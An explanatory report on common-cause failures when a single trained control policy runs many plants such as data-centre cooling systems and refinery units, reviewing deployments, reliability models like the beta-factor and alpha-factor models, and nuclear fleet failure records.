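# Correlated failures when one AI policy controls many plants

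## What it means for one AI policy to run many plants

In control engineering, a plant is the physical system being controlled, such as the chillers that cool a building, a refinery unit or a nuclear reactor. Sensors measure its temperatures, pressures and flows, and a control policy turns those readings into actions like opening a valve or slowing a fan. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote these policies by hand and tuned them for each plant. Over the past decade, some operators of data centres, commercial buildings and refineries have handed part of this work to trained models, often using one supplier's models at many sites.

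A fleet is a group of sites that share a policy or a supplier. Sharing saves money because each controller doesn't have to be built from scratch, but one fault can appear across the whole fleet at about the same time. Nuclear and process engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in hardware and conventional software. The deployments described below all involve trained models, and most of the public information about them comes from the companies that built or bought them.

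### The layers of control

Local control loops do the fastest and simplest work. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology as its reference plant. There, hot water from a boiler runs through a coil and warms the air that passes over it. A controller compares the air temperature with a target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve on the water pipe to reduce the difference, or error. Most such controllers use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which bases the correction on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. PID controllers are cheap and robust, but engineers have to retune them when the plant changes.

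Supervisory control chooses the setpoints for the local loops, which drive the valves and motors. In a large chiller plant, it also decides which machines run. This layer is usually a set of hand-written rules, which the building trade calls a Sequence of Operations. Some plants instead use model predictive control, in which a computer simulates the plant a few minutes or hours ahead and picks the settings with the best predicted results.

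A refinery or chemical works also has a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by cutting the fuel to a furnace. Engineers keep it apart from the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls does not also disable the protection against it. Office cooling rarely has such a system and relies on cut-outs built into the chillers. Finally, operators watch the plant, change setpoints, take loops into manual control and can shut equipment down.

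### What a learned policy may change

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use such a policy in a building's controls. It can tune the gains of a PID loop, replace the loop's controller, work in combination with model predictive control, or generate setpoints and schedules at the supervisory layer. Nearly all the well-documented deployments are of this last kind.

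Google's data centre cooling system is the best-known example. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud system that collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules.

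DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane later tried a similar method on the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The policy, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), read 50 measurements and issued 12 settings every five minutes, under 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. The building management system could modify any action before it reached the equipment. Energy use fell by about 9 and 13 percent at the two sites compared with Trane's own rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as reinforcement learning but does not apply the label to Google's data-centre system, because that system lacks a public primary source. The label matters little for shared failures, since the actions depend on trained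 networks in either case.

Other operators give their policies narrower authority. In Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the policy controls only the setpoint for supply airflow. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale*, which Cui, Yap and colleagues presented at a 2023 workshop, describes Amazon's policy for rooftop cooling units. That policy sets two thresholds that determine when a unit may cool with outside air. The temperature threshold must lie between 40 and 75°F, and the damper always stays at least 10 percent open. A badly wrong choice within those bounds would mostly waste energy. Building operators also entered the recommended values by hand, partly because automatic access would have included setpoints that can disable a unit completely.

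The vendor Imubit says in *Where real-time process optimization adds margin in oil and gas* that its refinery models write setpoints to the plant's existing control system, within limits that the plant's engineers set. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes one at the Big West refinery in Utah that adjusts the heat supplied to a distillation tower and the temperature of the liquid returning to it. The tower's throughput rose by 2 percent.

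These systems differ in speed as much as in authority. Amazon's recommendations came hourly and went through a person. Tan (2026) reports in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that Imubit's controllers act every few minutes. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling control to data centres, uses the power draw of server racks to anticipate heat and reports a response in under ten seconds. At that pace an operator can review what the policy did but cannot approve each command, so a shared fault would affect every site before anyone had compared what happened at each.

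### Common-cause, common-mode and cascading failure

Suppose a company has four data centres, and one policy sets the airflow at each. On a hot, humid afternoon the policy sets the airflow too low everywhere, and all four sites overheat within the hour. This is a common-cause failure, meaning two or more failures that happen at once or close together and result directly from one shared cause. A coupling factor is whatever exposes several items to the same cause. Here it is the identical policy; in other cases it might be a shared maintenance procedure or location. A common-cause failure that affects more than one site, as this one does, is a fleet event. Reliability engineers often summarise the exposure to such failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its counterparts.

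Common-mode failure means only that several items fail in the same way. The four overheated sites qualify, but so would four sites that overheated in the same week for unrelated reasons, such as a slipped fan belt at A, a clogged filter at B, a failed motor at C and an operator's mistake at D. A common cause can also produce different failures, which makes it harder to spot. A single faulty update might leave A too hot and B so cold that moisture condenses on the equipment, and an investigator who searched for matching symptoms would miss the connection.

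In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next. For example, site A overheats and shuts down its servers, the company's software moves the work to B, the extra heat overwhelms B's chillers, and the work from both sites moves to C. The policy at B and C may be sound, in which case a different policy at B would not have helped, but spare cooling capacity would have. Real events can combine the two mechanisms. A bad policy might shut down A and B together, and the displaced work might then overload C and D.

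### How much the sites share

Most data centres still relied on local, hand-tuned PID controllers in January 2025, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025), but learned control is spreading. When Trane agreed to buy the Montreal company BrainBox AI in December 2024, BrainBox's technology was in more than 14,000 commercial buildings, according to ACHR News' *Trane Plans to Acquire BrainBox AI* (2024). Sustainable Business News later quoted BrainBox as adding hundreds of buildings a week. The same technology was due to expand from three grocery distribution centres to more than 30, according to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025). Phaidra is extending its agents across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud company CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* confirms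 that AI agents help manage its cooling.

The risk of a fleet event depends heavily on how many different policies the buildings run, which a count of buildings doesn't measure. Fourteen thousand buildings could in principle run one policy or fourteen thousand.

Controllers share a policy most closely when their neural networks have identical weights, the numbers set during training. Two controllers with the same weights and the same readings will normally issue the same command. At Amazon, Cui and colleagues trained one policy per site and applied it to every rooftop unit there. With more than 10,000 units at more than 200 sites, that is about 50 units per policy.

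Running identical weights at separate sites is still mainly a research goal. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues write in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) that most control policies work well only in the building they were developed for. *Building2Building* (2026) makes the same point and proposes training each policy on a large range of buildings. Goldfeder and colleagues have set up a competition to develop what they call a universal controller. Entrants develop a policy on six simulated buildings, and the organisers score it on six unseen ones in unfamiliar climates. The final deadline is in January 2027, and trials at four real sites are due to follow.

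Early results suggest that a universal controller, a single policy that works in many buildings, is within reach, at least in simulation. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) tested one policy on three sets of six unseen buildings. The policy's penalty score was 29 to 40 percent below that of a basic controller written from an industry guideline, and 4 to 17 percent below that of a tuned version. Poor transfer between buildings has usefully forced suppliers to fit a separate model to each one. If universal controllers work, the main technical obstacle to running identical weights in thousands of buildings disappears. Owners will want these controllers because tuning each building separately is expensive.

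A looser arrangement is to tune one base model for each site. Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* describes AI agents for running its facilities, which staff can clone and redeploy across sites with minimal retraining. These agents mostly recognise patterns and make forecasts, and people still make the decisions that need judgment. Phaidra's agents may work this way too. The company's *Liquid Cooling Agent* advertises that they continuously adapt to each site's conditions, but doesn't specify whether they start from a common model.

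Most documented deployments use one pipeline (the same algorithm, code and data preparation) to train separate models. Luo and colleagues used one algorithm at both of their facilities but retrained it daily on each facility's own data. Imubit trains its model of each refinery unit on that unit's history, and PTQ reports more than 90 applications of the technology in refining. In 2021, Phaidra trained its agent for a Merck chiller plant on that plant's own records.

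Separate weights remove one coupling factor but leave several others. Amazon's pipeline uses a single file to translate different manufacturers' sensor names into standard ones, and an error in that file could feed the wrong measurement to every site with the affected equipment. The training environment also assumes a fixed airflow and supply temperature. Amazon retrains all of its roughly 200 models every quarter, so a mistake introduced between two rounds would reach the whole fleet at once. Shared experience also has benefits. Luo and colleagues turned the data faults they found at their first facility, such as stuck sensors and mismatched units, into a checklist that sped up work at the second, though any omissions in the checklist would carry over too.

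The loosest link between plants is a shared host, update channel or support team. In Google's system, the shared host is the cloud, which computes the actions for several data centres and sends them out. At Big West, by contrast, the controller runs on the refinery's premises, fully isolated from the cloud environment where engineers train and develop it. That protects the running controller from a cloud outage, but the refinery still depends on the vendor's pipeline and support staff. A fleet can therefore be tightly coupled in one respect and loosely coupled in another.

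Gamble and Gao do not specify whether Google's data centres used one trained network or several. Meta piloted its method in one region in 2021 and was extending it to its existing data centres by 2024, but did not specify whether the sites would share weights. Meta trains its policy in a physics-based simulator that it also expects to use for new data centres, so a wrong assumption about airflow in the simulator could affect several sites even if each had its own model.

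Some AI systems span many plants without controlling any of them. TechInformed reports that the oil company Aramco uses models from the automation supplier Emerson to plan production across its refineries. A bad forecast from these models would still affect several refineries, but it would pass through planners and operators first.

### When simultaneous failure is worse

The harm from simultaneous failures depends on how much the plants back one another up. Suppose each of the four data centres in the earlier example can serve 100 units of demand a day, and customers need 300 in total. If each site fails on a different day, the remaining three carry the full load and customers lose nothing. If the sites fail in pairs on two days, customers lose 100 units on each of those days. If all four fail on the same day, customers lose all 300. Each site is down for one day in every case, so average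 availability is the same. Customers who spread their work over several sites for safety lose that protection when the sites share a fault, and the same is true of a region that buys its fuel from several refineries.

Simultaneous failures can cause more total downtime than scattered ones because repair crews and spare parts are limited. If one crew needs a day to fix a site, four failures at separate times cause four site-days of outage. If all four sites fail at once, the crew doesn't finish the last one until the fourth day, and the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 site-days. Spare parts also run short, because a company that stocks one spare compressor for four sites has assumed that two will seldom break together. Software faults are a partial exception. If the equipment is undamaged and each site has a fallback controller (a simpler local controller that can take over from the AI policy),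 operators can switch every site over at once and then fix the whole fleet with one correction.

A shared electricity grid adds another risk. The grid absorbs a sudden change in demand at one site as ordinary variation, but the same change at dozens of sites in the same minute may require emergency reserves.

In other settings the timing makes little difference. Four office buildings with separate tenants produce about the same total discomfort whether they overheat on the same day or on four different days. When plants depend on one another in a chain, it is better for them to fail together. If four stages of a production line each fail for a day, the line stops for four days when the failures fall on different days, but for only one when they coincide. Large AI computing jobs are somewhat similar. CoreWeave points out that one under-performing chip can slow a job that runs on as many as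 100,000 chips. A customer whose job spans all four data centres would therefore lose less from one shared outage than from four separate ones.

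## How shared causes change the odds of losing many sites at once

If 100 sites each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, about one fails in an average year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 8 in 100 million. If a tenth of each site's failures instead come from a cause that makes every site fail at once, such as a fault in a shared policy, the chance that all 100 fail together in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. The average number of failures hardly changes, because each site still has about a 1 percent chance of failing each year.

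| | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | about 1 | about 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 40% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

An operator could not tell from ordinary records which of the two fleets it had. The fleet with the shared cause has slightly more years without any failure, and there is a 99 percent chance that the shared cause will not occur in a decade of operation.

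The same arithmetic limits what backups can achieve. Zio (2025) considers a system whose components each fail with a probability of 0.2 and asks how many must run in parallel to bring the chance of total failure below 1 in 10 billion. If they fail independently, the answer is 15. But if all 15 share a power supply that fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the system fails at least that often, or about 300,000 times as often as it would with independent failures. With that shared supply, eight components would do nearly as well as 15.

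### How correlation widens the spread

The correlation ρ between two sites is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. An analyst can estimate it by writing each site's history as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each period in which the site failed, and correlating the rows. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies this measure to pairs of programs over a million test cases.

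For n sites that each fail with probability p, the number of failures is a sum of n ones and zeros. Each site contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of that sum. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of sites adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is

Variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 independent sites and p at 1 percent, the variance is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 1. In the fleet with the shared cause, ρ is about 0.1, so the last bracket is about 11 and the standard deviation rises to 3.3. Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, a correlation that is negligible between two sites matters in a large fleet. With 100 sites, a ρ of 0.01 doubles the variance.

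However many sites a fleet has, the variance of the fraction that fail is at least ρp(1 − p), where p is each site's probability of failure and ρ is the correlation between failures at any two sites. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is never lower than it would be for ten independent sites with the same p.

### Where the correlation comes from

Failures at sites that run the same policy are correlated through the conditions the sites share, such as a heat wave, a software version or a change in the format of sensor data. Call these conditions W. Let q(W) be the chance that a site fails under conditions W, and assume that sites fail independently once W is fixed.

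A site's overall chance of failing is the average of q over all conditions, so p = E[q]. Under any particular W, two sites both fail with probability q(W) × q(W). Averaged over all conditions, they fail together with probability E[q²], whereas independent sites would do so with probability p². The difference, E[q²] − p², is the variance of q, and it is also the covariance between the two sites. Dividing it by the variance of a single site's outcome gives the correlation:

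ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions two sites that share conditions fail together at least as often as independent sites would. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs uses the same algebra.

Suppose each site's daily chance of failing, q, is 0.5 on the 1 percent of days that are extremely hot and humid, and 0.005 on all others. The average chance, p, is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or just under 1 percent. The chance that two given sites fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000025, or about 0.25 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if failures were independent. The correlation is about 0.25. Once one site has failed, any other site has about a 25 percent chance of failing that day. A fleet of 100 sites would average half a failure on an ordinary day and 50 on an extremely hot and humid one.

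In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen use "positive dependence" to mean that the failure of one item makes the failure of another more likely. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured strong positive dependence between pairs of AI agents that shared a model, though those agents were not controlling plants.

Even when every site runs identical weights, ρ still depends on the sites, and comes closer to 1 the more alike they are. If copies of a deterministic policy received exactly the same readings on identical plants, either all of them would act wrongly or none would, so q would always be 0 or 1 and ρ would be 1. Real sites differ in weather, equipment and load, so on a given day only some of them may enter the policy's failure region, the set of input conditions under which it acts wrongly.

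The calculation goes wrong if W omits a shared condition. An analyst who includes the weather but forgets the software update will treat the sites as independent on days when they are not, and will usually underestimate ρ. Cascading failures also violate the independence assumption, because one site's failure directly changes another's chance of failing.

Even a correct ρ does not determine the chance of losing every site at once. In the heat example, ten or more sites fail on about one day in 100, but the chance that all 100 fail is negligible. Another fleet with the same p and ρ could get its correlation from a shared cause that always disables every site. It would lose all 100 on about one day in 400 and almost never lose between ten and 99. A customer who needs 60 working sites would prefer the second fleet, while a customer who needs only one would prefer the first.

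### The beta-factor model

Engineers rarely know q(W), but they usually have a record of failures. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used a handful of models to estimate from these records the probability that several components fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish explicit models, which include each shared cause separately, from implicit models, which cover the remaining causes with a few numbers. The four best-known implicit models grew out of work on reactor hardware such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, and each amounts to an assumption about how q varies.

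The simplest way to model shared-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. When the shared cause occurs, every component fails. The 100-site example at the start of this section is a beta-factor model with Q at 1 percent and β at 0.1.

The model needs only Q and β, which helps explain its popularity. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, calls it the most widely adopted approach in the nuclear, railway and process industries and counts 20 variants. Where failure data are scarce, engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training. According to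 Rausand and Lundteigen, it gives β values of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers, the computers that make a safety system's decisions, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves.

Govardhan Rao finds that this checklist often gives conservative values and reflects the technology available when the standard was written. For identical software, the values could easily be too low. A ceiling of 5 percent means that at least 95 percent of a controller's failures affect that controller alone, which is hard to believe when every copy contains the same programming mistake.

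The all-or-nothing assumption also distorts the result. In the heat example, a beta-factor model with the right average and correlation would predict losing ten or more sites on one day in 400, when the true figure is one in 100. It would also predict days when every site is lost, which never happen in the example.

Keeping β fixed when the hardware improves leads to an underestimate of the shared risk. Suppose the owner of the 100 sites installs better fans and halves each site's independent failures, from 0.9 to 0.45 percent a year. The faulty policy still causes failures in 0.1 percent of years, so β rises from 10 to 18 percent. An engineer who kept β at 10 percent would calculate a shared risk of 0.055 percent, nearly half the earlier figure, even though better fans don't prevent software faults.

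### The multiple Greek letter model

The multiple Greek letter model drops the assumption that a shared cause always disables every component. Here β is the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component. Given that, γ is the probability that at least three components share it, δ that at least four do, and so on.

If four data centres each have a failure probability Q of 1 percent, β is 0.1, and γ and δ are both 0.5, then all four fail from a shared cause with probability βγδQ, or 1 in 4,000. The beta-factor model would give 1 in 1,000. The probability that a specific pair fails and the other two keep running is β(1 − γ)Q/3, or 1 in 6,000. The division by three accounts for each site having three possible partners.

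A group of m components needs m − 1 of these letters, so a fleet of 100 sites needs 99. The later letters depend on increasingly rare events, since analysts can estimate the chance of a fifty-first site failing only from failures that have already spread to 50. Where data are this scarce, analysts use judgment. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a related method from Norway, the multiple beta-factor model, in which experts set the chance that a third component fails when two already have at 0.5. Their table of correction factors only goes up to six components.

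The model also assumes symmetry, meaning that every pair of components is equally likely to fail together. A real fleet has clusters. Two sites in the same city with the same chillers and software version have more in common than two on different continents, and a single set of letters cannot represent that difference.

### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model is based on failure events instead of individual components. The factor αₖ is the fraction of all failure events in which exactly k components fail. An analyst estimates it by dividing the number of such events by the total number of failure events.

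Suppose the four data centres have had 100 failure events. In 95 of them one site failed, in two a pair failed, in one three sites failed, and in two all four failed. Then α₄ is 0.02. Those 100 events contain 95 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 110 site failures, and eight of the 110 happened in four-site events. If each site's total failure probability is 1 percent, all four fail together with a probability of 8/110 of 1 percent, or about 1 in 1,400. The general formula for a specific set of k components out of m is

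Qₖ = (k / C(m − 1, k − 1)) × (αₖ / Σjαⱼ) × Q,

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose a given component's k − 1 partners and Σjαⱼ is the average number of components that fail per event.

Shared events are 5 percent of the events in this example but account for 15 of the 110 site failures, so β is about 14 percent. The gap between the two percentages widens as the fleet grows. In the 100-site example, where β is 10 percent, only about one event in 900 is shared. An operator that counted events would probably log hundreds of single-site failures before the first shared event and might conclude that shared causes were trivial.

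The US nuclear industry has the data for this method because it has pooled its failure reports for decades. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* publishes alpha factors and Greek letters based on 15 years of data. But *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of common-cause events recorded each year fell about tenfold between 1997–2001 and 2017–2020. This decline is good for the reactors but makes the estimates harder to update.

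Ma and colleagues also describe a newer version that calculates separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. An analyst can use it to estimate how far a design error would spread, separately from failures such as worn bearings. None of the groups is specific to software, so a programming mistake would presumably count as a design error, as would a badly designed pump.

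The estimate also depends on how operators discover failures. The formula above assumes that they test all the components together, but many plants test them in rotation, which gives a shared fault several chances to show up. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, found that the choice between these two assumptions changed the estimated alpha factor for pairs of diesel generators by about a factor of two. Failure records generally don't specify which kind of test produced them. A fleet operator would need to record whether a fault appeared at every site under live load or whether engineers found it at one site and then looked for it at the others.

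Large groups of components are again hard to model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges in *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* that groups spanning several systems would be too large and complex to be practical in either the alpha-factor or the Greek letter model. VTT, a Finnish research centre, simplified its model of a reactor's digital controls partly because some groups had more than eight components.

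The NRC has faced a similar problem at power stations with more than one reactor. Its database records events one reactor at a time, so analysts have to compare reports to find a cause that affected two. For now, the NRC recommends that they multiply most of the shared-failure factors by 0.1 when the components belong to different reactors. That discount is reasonable for pumps, which have different surroundings and wear at different rates, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a control policy, because every plant runs the same code.

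In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe the alpha factor as an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. The beta and Greek letter models also use ratios, so all three assume that a ratio from past systems holds for a new one. For a fleet of learned policies, there are few past systems from which to estimate that ratio.

### The binomial failure rate model

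The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, represents the shared cause itself as shocks that arrive at random at some average rate. Each shock gives every component the same chance r of failing, independently of the others. Components also fail on their own between shocks. The bad days in the heat example are shocks of this kind, with r = 0.5.

Rausand and Lundteigen analyze a system with three channels that fails only if all three do. Each channel fails on its own 5 times per million hours. Shocks arrive 10 times per million hours, and each shock disables each channel with probability r = 0.2, so it disables all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. With a test once a year, the system's average probability of being unavailable is 3.7 in 10,000, and shocks account for about 94 percent of that. If the system needs two working channels, it fails when a shock disables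 two or three of them, which 10.4 percent of shocks do, and the average probability rises to 65 in 10,000. The beta-factor model would have given both designs the same contribution from shared causes.

This model has few parameters regardless of group size, so it suits a large fleet. But shocks are hard to count because one that disables nothing usually leaves no record. Single failures are also ambiguous, since either a shock or ordinary wear may have caused them. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, derived separate estimates for data in which analysts can tell these causes apart and data in which they can't.

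Conditions that nearly caused a failure are easier to find with software than with pumps, because operators can store a site's sensor readings and run the policy on them again. They would still need a way to judge which of the policy's actions were wrong.

The model's weak point for identical software is its assumption that components fail independently once a shock arrives. With 100 sites and r at 0.2, nearly every shock disables between 10 and 30 sites, and the chance that one disables all 100 is effectively zero. But one bad policy update might trip three sites with an unusual valve, and the next might trip every site in the fleet. An extended version of the model, which appears in a summary table from MIT OCW, adds a second kind of shock that disables every component. This makes a total loss possible, but the analyst has to estimate how often such shocks occur, probably without ever having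 seen one.

### Listing the shared causes

Some shared causes are known in advance, and an operator can model them explicitly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) does this for groups of computing satellites, which share software updates, encryption keys and power equipment. For temporary failures, it multiplies each event's yearly rate by the average product of the fraction of capacity lost and the duration, then adds up the results.

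An update that fails once in ten years and stops 40 of the 100 sites for two days causes an expected downtime of 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08 days per site per year. An event that stops every site for eight days once in a century causes the same expected downtime. The second would do far more damage to customers who rely on having several sites, so the operator needs the list of events as well as the total expected downtime.

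Ma and colleagues similarly divide common-cause failures in digital reactor controls into two kinds, which they call internal and external. In an internal failure, redundant parts of the control system fail together, for instance because they run the same software. In an external one, a single digital failure disables several pieces of equipment that depend on it. They recommend that analysts put the external kind directly into the plant's logic model. If an AI-controlled fleet lost a cloud server that computes actions for every site, the failure would be external in this sense, and its effects would be fairly easy to trace. Copies of a policy that make the same mistake at separate sites are closer to the internal kind, for which an analyst still needs something like a beta factor.

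### Putting numbers on software failures in reactors

Digital reactor controls offer the closest precedent for estimating such a factor, although their software is conventional and does not learn. VTT explains that the task is hard because software fails from mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not from random wear as a pump does. Such a mistake can affect the plant in many ways. Reactor software also fails too rarely to provide useful statistics, while very cautious guesses would dominate the plant's risk assessment.

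Porthin and Taurines describe one way to estimate the software's failure probability, based on the complexity of the program and how thoroughly it was verified. Neither measure transfers easily to a neural network. The code that runs a network can be short and simple, because most of the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a full calculation for a digital reactor trip system, which shuts down a reactor by releasing its control rods. The system has four divisions, each with two processors that pass on trip signals, and all eight processors run the same software. The team lacked failure data, so they assumed that software faults come from human errors during development. They estimated a software failure probability of 1.87 in 10,000 for each processor, based on the estimated chance of such errors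 and a comparison of the development process's quality with that of similar systems.

The team then divided that probability among groups. Standard beta-factor models place each component in one group, but the team used a modified version that allows several, each with its own β. Every processor belonged to two groups, one containing all eight processors and one containing the pair in its division, since the inputs can differ between divisions. The β values came from a checklist written for hardware, which could not produce a value above 0.3. The team widened the range to between 0.001 and 0.999 and gave more weight to human factors and software diversity.

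| Share of a processor's failures | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors fail together | 42.9% | 4.5% |
| Both processors in a division fail together | 56.8% | 12.3% |
| The processor fails alone | 0.3% | 83.2% |

By this estimate, nearly all software failures are shared. The probability that all eight processors fail from a software fault is about 8 in 100,000, roughly 37 times the probability for hardware.

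These values are structured expert judgments. More than half of the 42.9 percent comes from one checklist answer, that the software has no diversity. Lowering the score for separation by one grade would raise the figure to 56.8 percent. Bao and colleagues' treatment of another set of 16 processors is harder to defend, because they assume that these run the same software on the same inputs, yet assign 43 percent of the software failure probability to processors failing alone. Unless the processors differ in timing or internal memory, identical programs with identical inputs should fail together, so that share should be close to zero.

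Bao and colleagues calculate a failure probability of 1.27 in a million for the whole trip system. They attribute more than 95 percent of it to control rods that jam mechanically, and conclude that shared software failures have no significant effect. But the chance that software disables all eight processors is more than 60 times the failure probability of the whole system. The result must therefore depend on other ways of shutting down the reactor, probably including manual shutdown by an operator. A cooling fleet without comparable backups could not assume that shared software failures are insignificant.

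The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, proposed a simpler approach in 2021. The analyst assumes the shared software failure happens (a probability of 1) and calculates how much the plant's risk rises. Bao and colleagues object that this hides the safety gains of digital controls and can lead owners to pay for diversity where it makes little difference. Their objection is strongest where engineers have decades of similar software to compare. For a learned policy, which has no such history, an assumed failure is easier to defend than a β chosen from a checklist. The operator of an AI-controlled fleet can assume the policy acts wrongly at every site on the same day, then check whether local limits and fallback controllers would keep enough sites running.

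## What nuclear and offshore records show about failures across sites

Nuclear power has the longest records of shared failures, and Norway's oil and gas industry has a smaller set. Almost all of these failures involve hardware such as pumps, valves and sensors. A few involve conventional control logic, and none involve learned policies. The records show what kinds of fault have reached more than one site and how people found them, but they can't supply a failure rate for a trained model.

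### Shared failures at more than one reactor

Twelve countries pool their reports of common-cause failures in reactor safety equipment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) examines the failures that affected more than one reactor. Analysts searched the shared database for events that earlier reviewers had marked as affecting several reactors, and for keywords such as "fleet". They found 87 events, covered by 192 reports because countries usually file a separate report for each reactor.

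In 57 of these events, reactors at one site shared a design, a procedure or staff, which the agency calls internal factors. In another 14, the link was external, meaning that reactors at one site shared their surroundings or a physical connection, such as a cooling-water intake channel. The remaining 16 were fleet events, which involved sites with no physical connection to each other.

| Type of event | Events | Events in which every affected component failed completely |
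|---|---|---|
| One site, internal factors | 57 | 4 |
| One site, external factors | 14 | 4 |
| Several sites (fleet events) | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 9 |

About 10 percent of the events were complete failures, and external factors caused a large share of these, four in all. In three of the four, material such as fish or ice blocked the water intake. In the fourth, divers doing maintenance let air into the pumps. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a blocked intake cuts off water to every pump at once, while flawed parts usually deteriorate at different speeds. A shared cloud server similarly exposes every plant that depends on it to a single failure.

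All 16 fleet events came from internal factors. Identical design was the only link in 13 of them and contributed to one more. The other two came from organisational factors such as faulty procedures. Five events affected two sites, two affected three, five affected four and one affected five. The number of sites was unclear for the other three. In about two thirds of the events, the failures at different sites occurred within a year of one another.

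In one of these events, several pumps had unsuitable motor connectors. Steam from a broken pipe would have short-circuited them, so the pumps might have failed in an accident that required them. In another, a manufacturer stopped making a grease, and plants replaced it with one unsuitable for their pumps. A third began during construction, when builders swapped the lines to the level gauges on tanks of emergency water. The low-level signal could not trigger, but routine tests didn't reveal the mistake because they never emptied the tanks.

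The closest parallel to a faulty control policy is a fleet event involving conventional control logic. The logic did not allow for every accident, and in some accidents several motor-driven valves would not have opened fully. Like a policy with a failure region, the logic worked under ordinary conditions but would have failed under particular ones.

Only one of the 16 fleet events was a complete failure. In it, several plants of the same type had level sensors connected to the vessel in the wrong place. The sensors read too high, and the switches that depended on them did not trigger when needed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that tests under real operating conditions would have exposed the problem. In seven other events, no component had failed completely by the time engineers found the fault.

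Design was the sole or main root cause in 52 of the 87 events, or about 60 percent, compared with nearly 50 percent across the whole database. Human actions were the main root cause in only three. One likely reason is that builders copy a design mistake into every plant, whereas a technician's slip affects only the equipment that person works on. An error in a shared AI policy would also be copied to every plant that uses it.

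Only nine of the 87 events came to light because a plant needed the equipment. Tests, maintenance and monitoring revealed at least 64 of the others. Of the 78 events that did not become complete failures, the analysts credited inspection or maintenance with preventing this in 22, testing in 21 and the slow development of the fault in ten. They could identify no defence in 15. Most of these defences require time between the first sign of trouble and the last failure, and a software fault that acts everywhere at once leaves very little time.

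The count of 16 is probably too low, because nobody searched specifically for fleet events and the second of the project's two workshops excluded them to focus on single sites. The share of fleet events among the 87 is therefore not an estimate of how often shared failures spread between sites. The database also contains no events in which an external factor affected several sites, although the agency acknowledges that severe ones have happened.

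### Why a site's risk model leaves fleet events out

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also suggests how to use its findings in a multi-unit safety assessment, which calculates the chance of accidents at a site with several reactors. Analysts would model shared connections explicitly and put similar components at neighbouring reactors into one common-cause group. They would leave out fleet events, because similar failures at different sites typically have no direct dependency on one another, but can still use them to decide which kinds of failure to include.

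This is reasonable for a model of a single site. Bad grease at site B doesn't affect whether site A's reactors will suffer damage unless A relies on B for something, and A's own model should already include the bad grease at A. The same argument applies to software.

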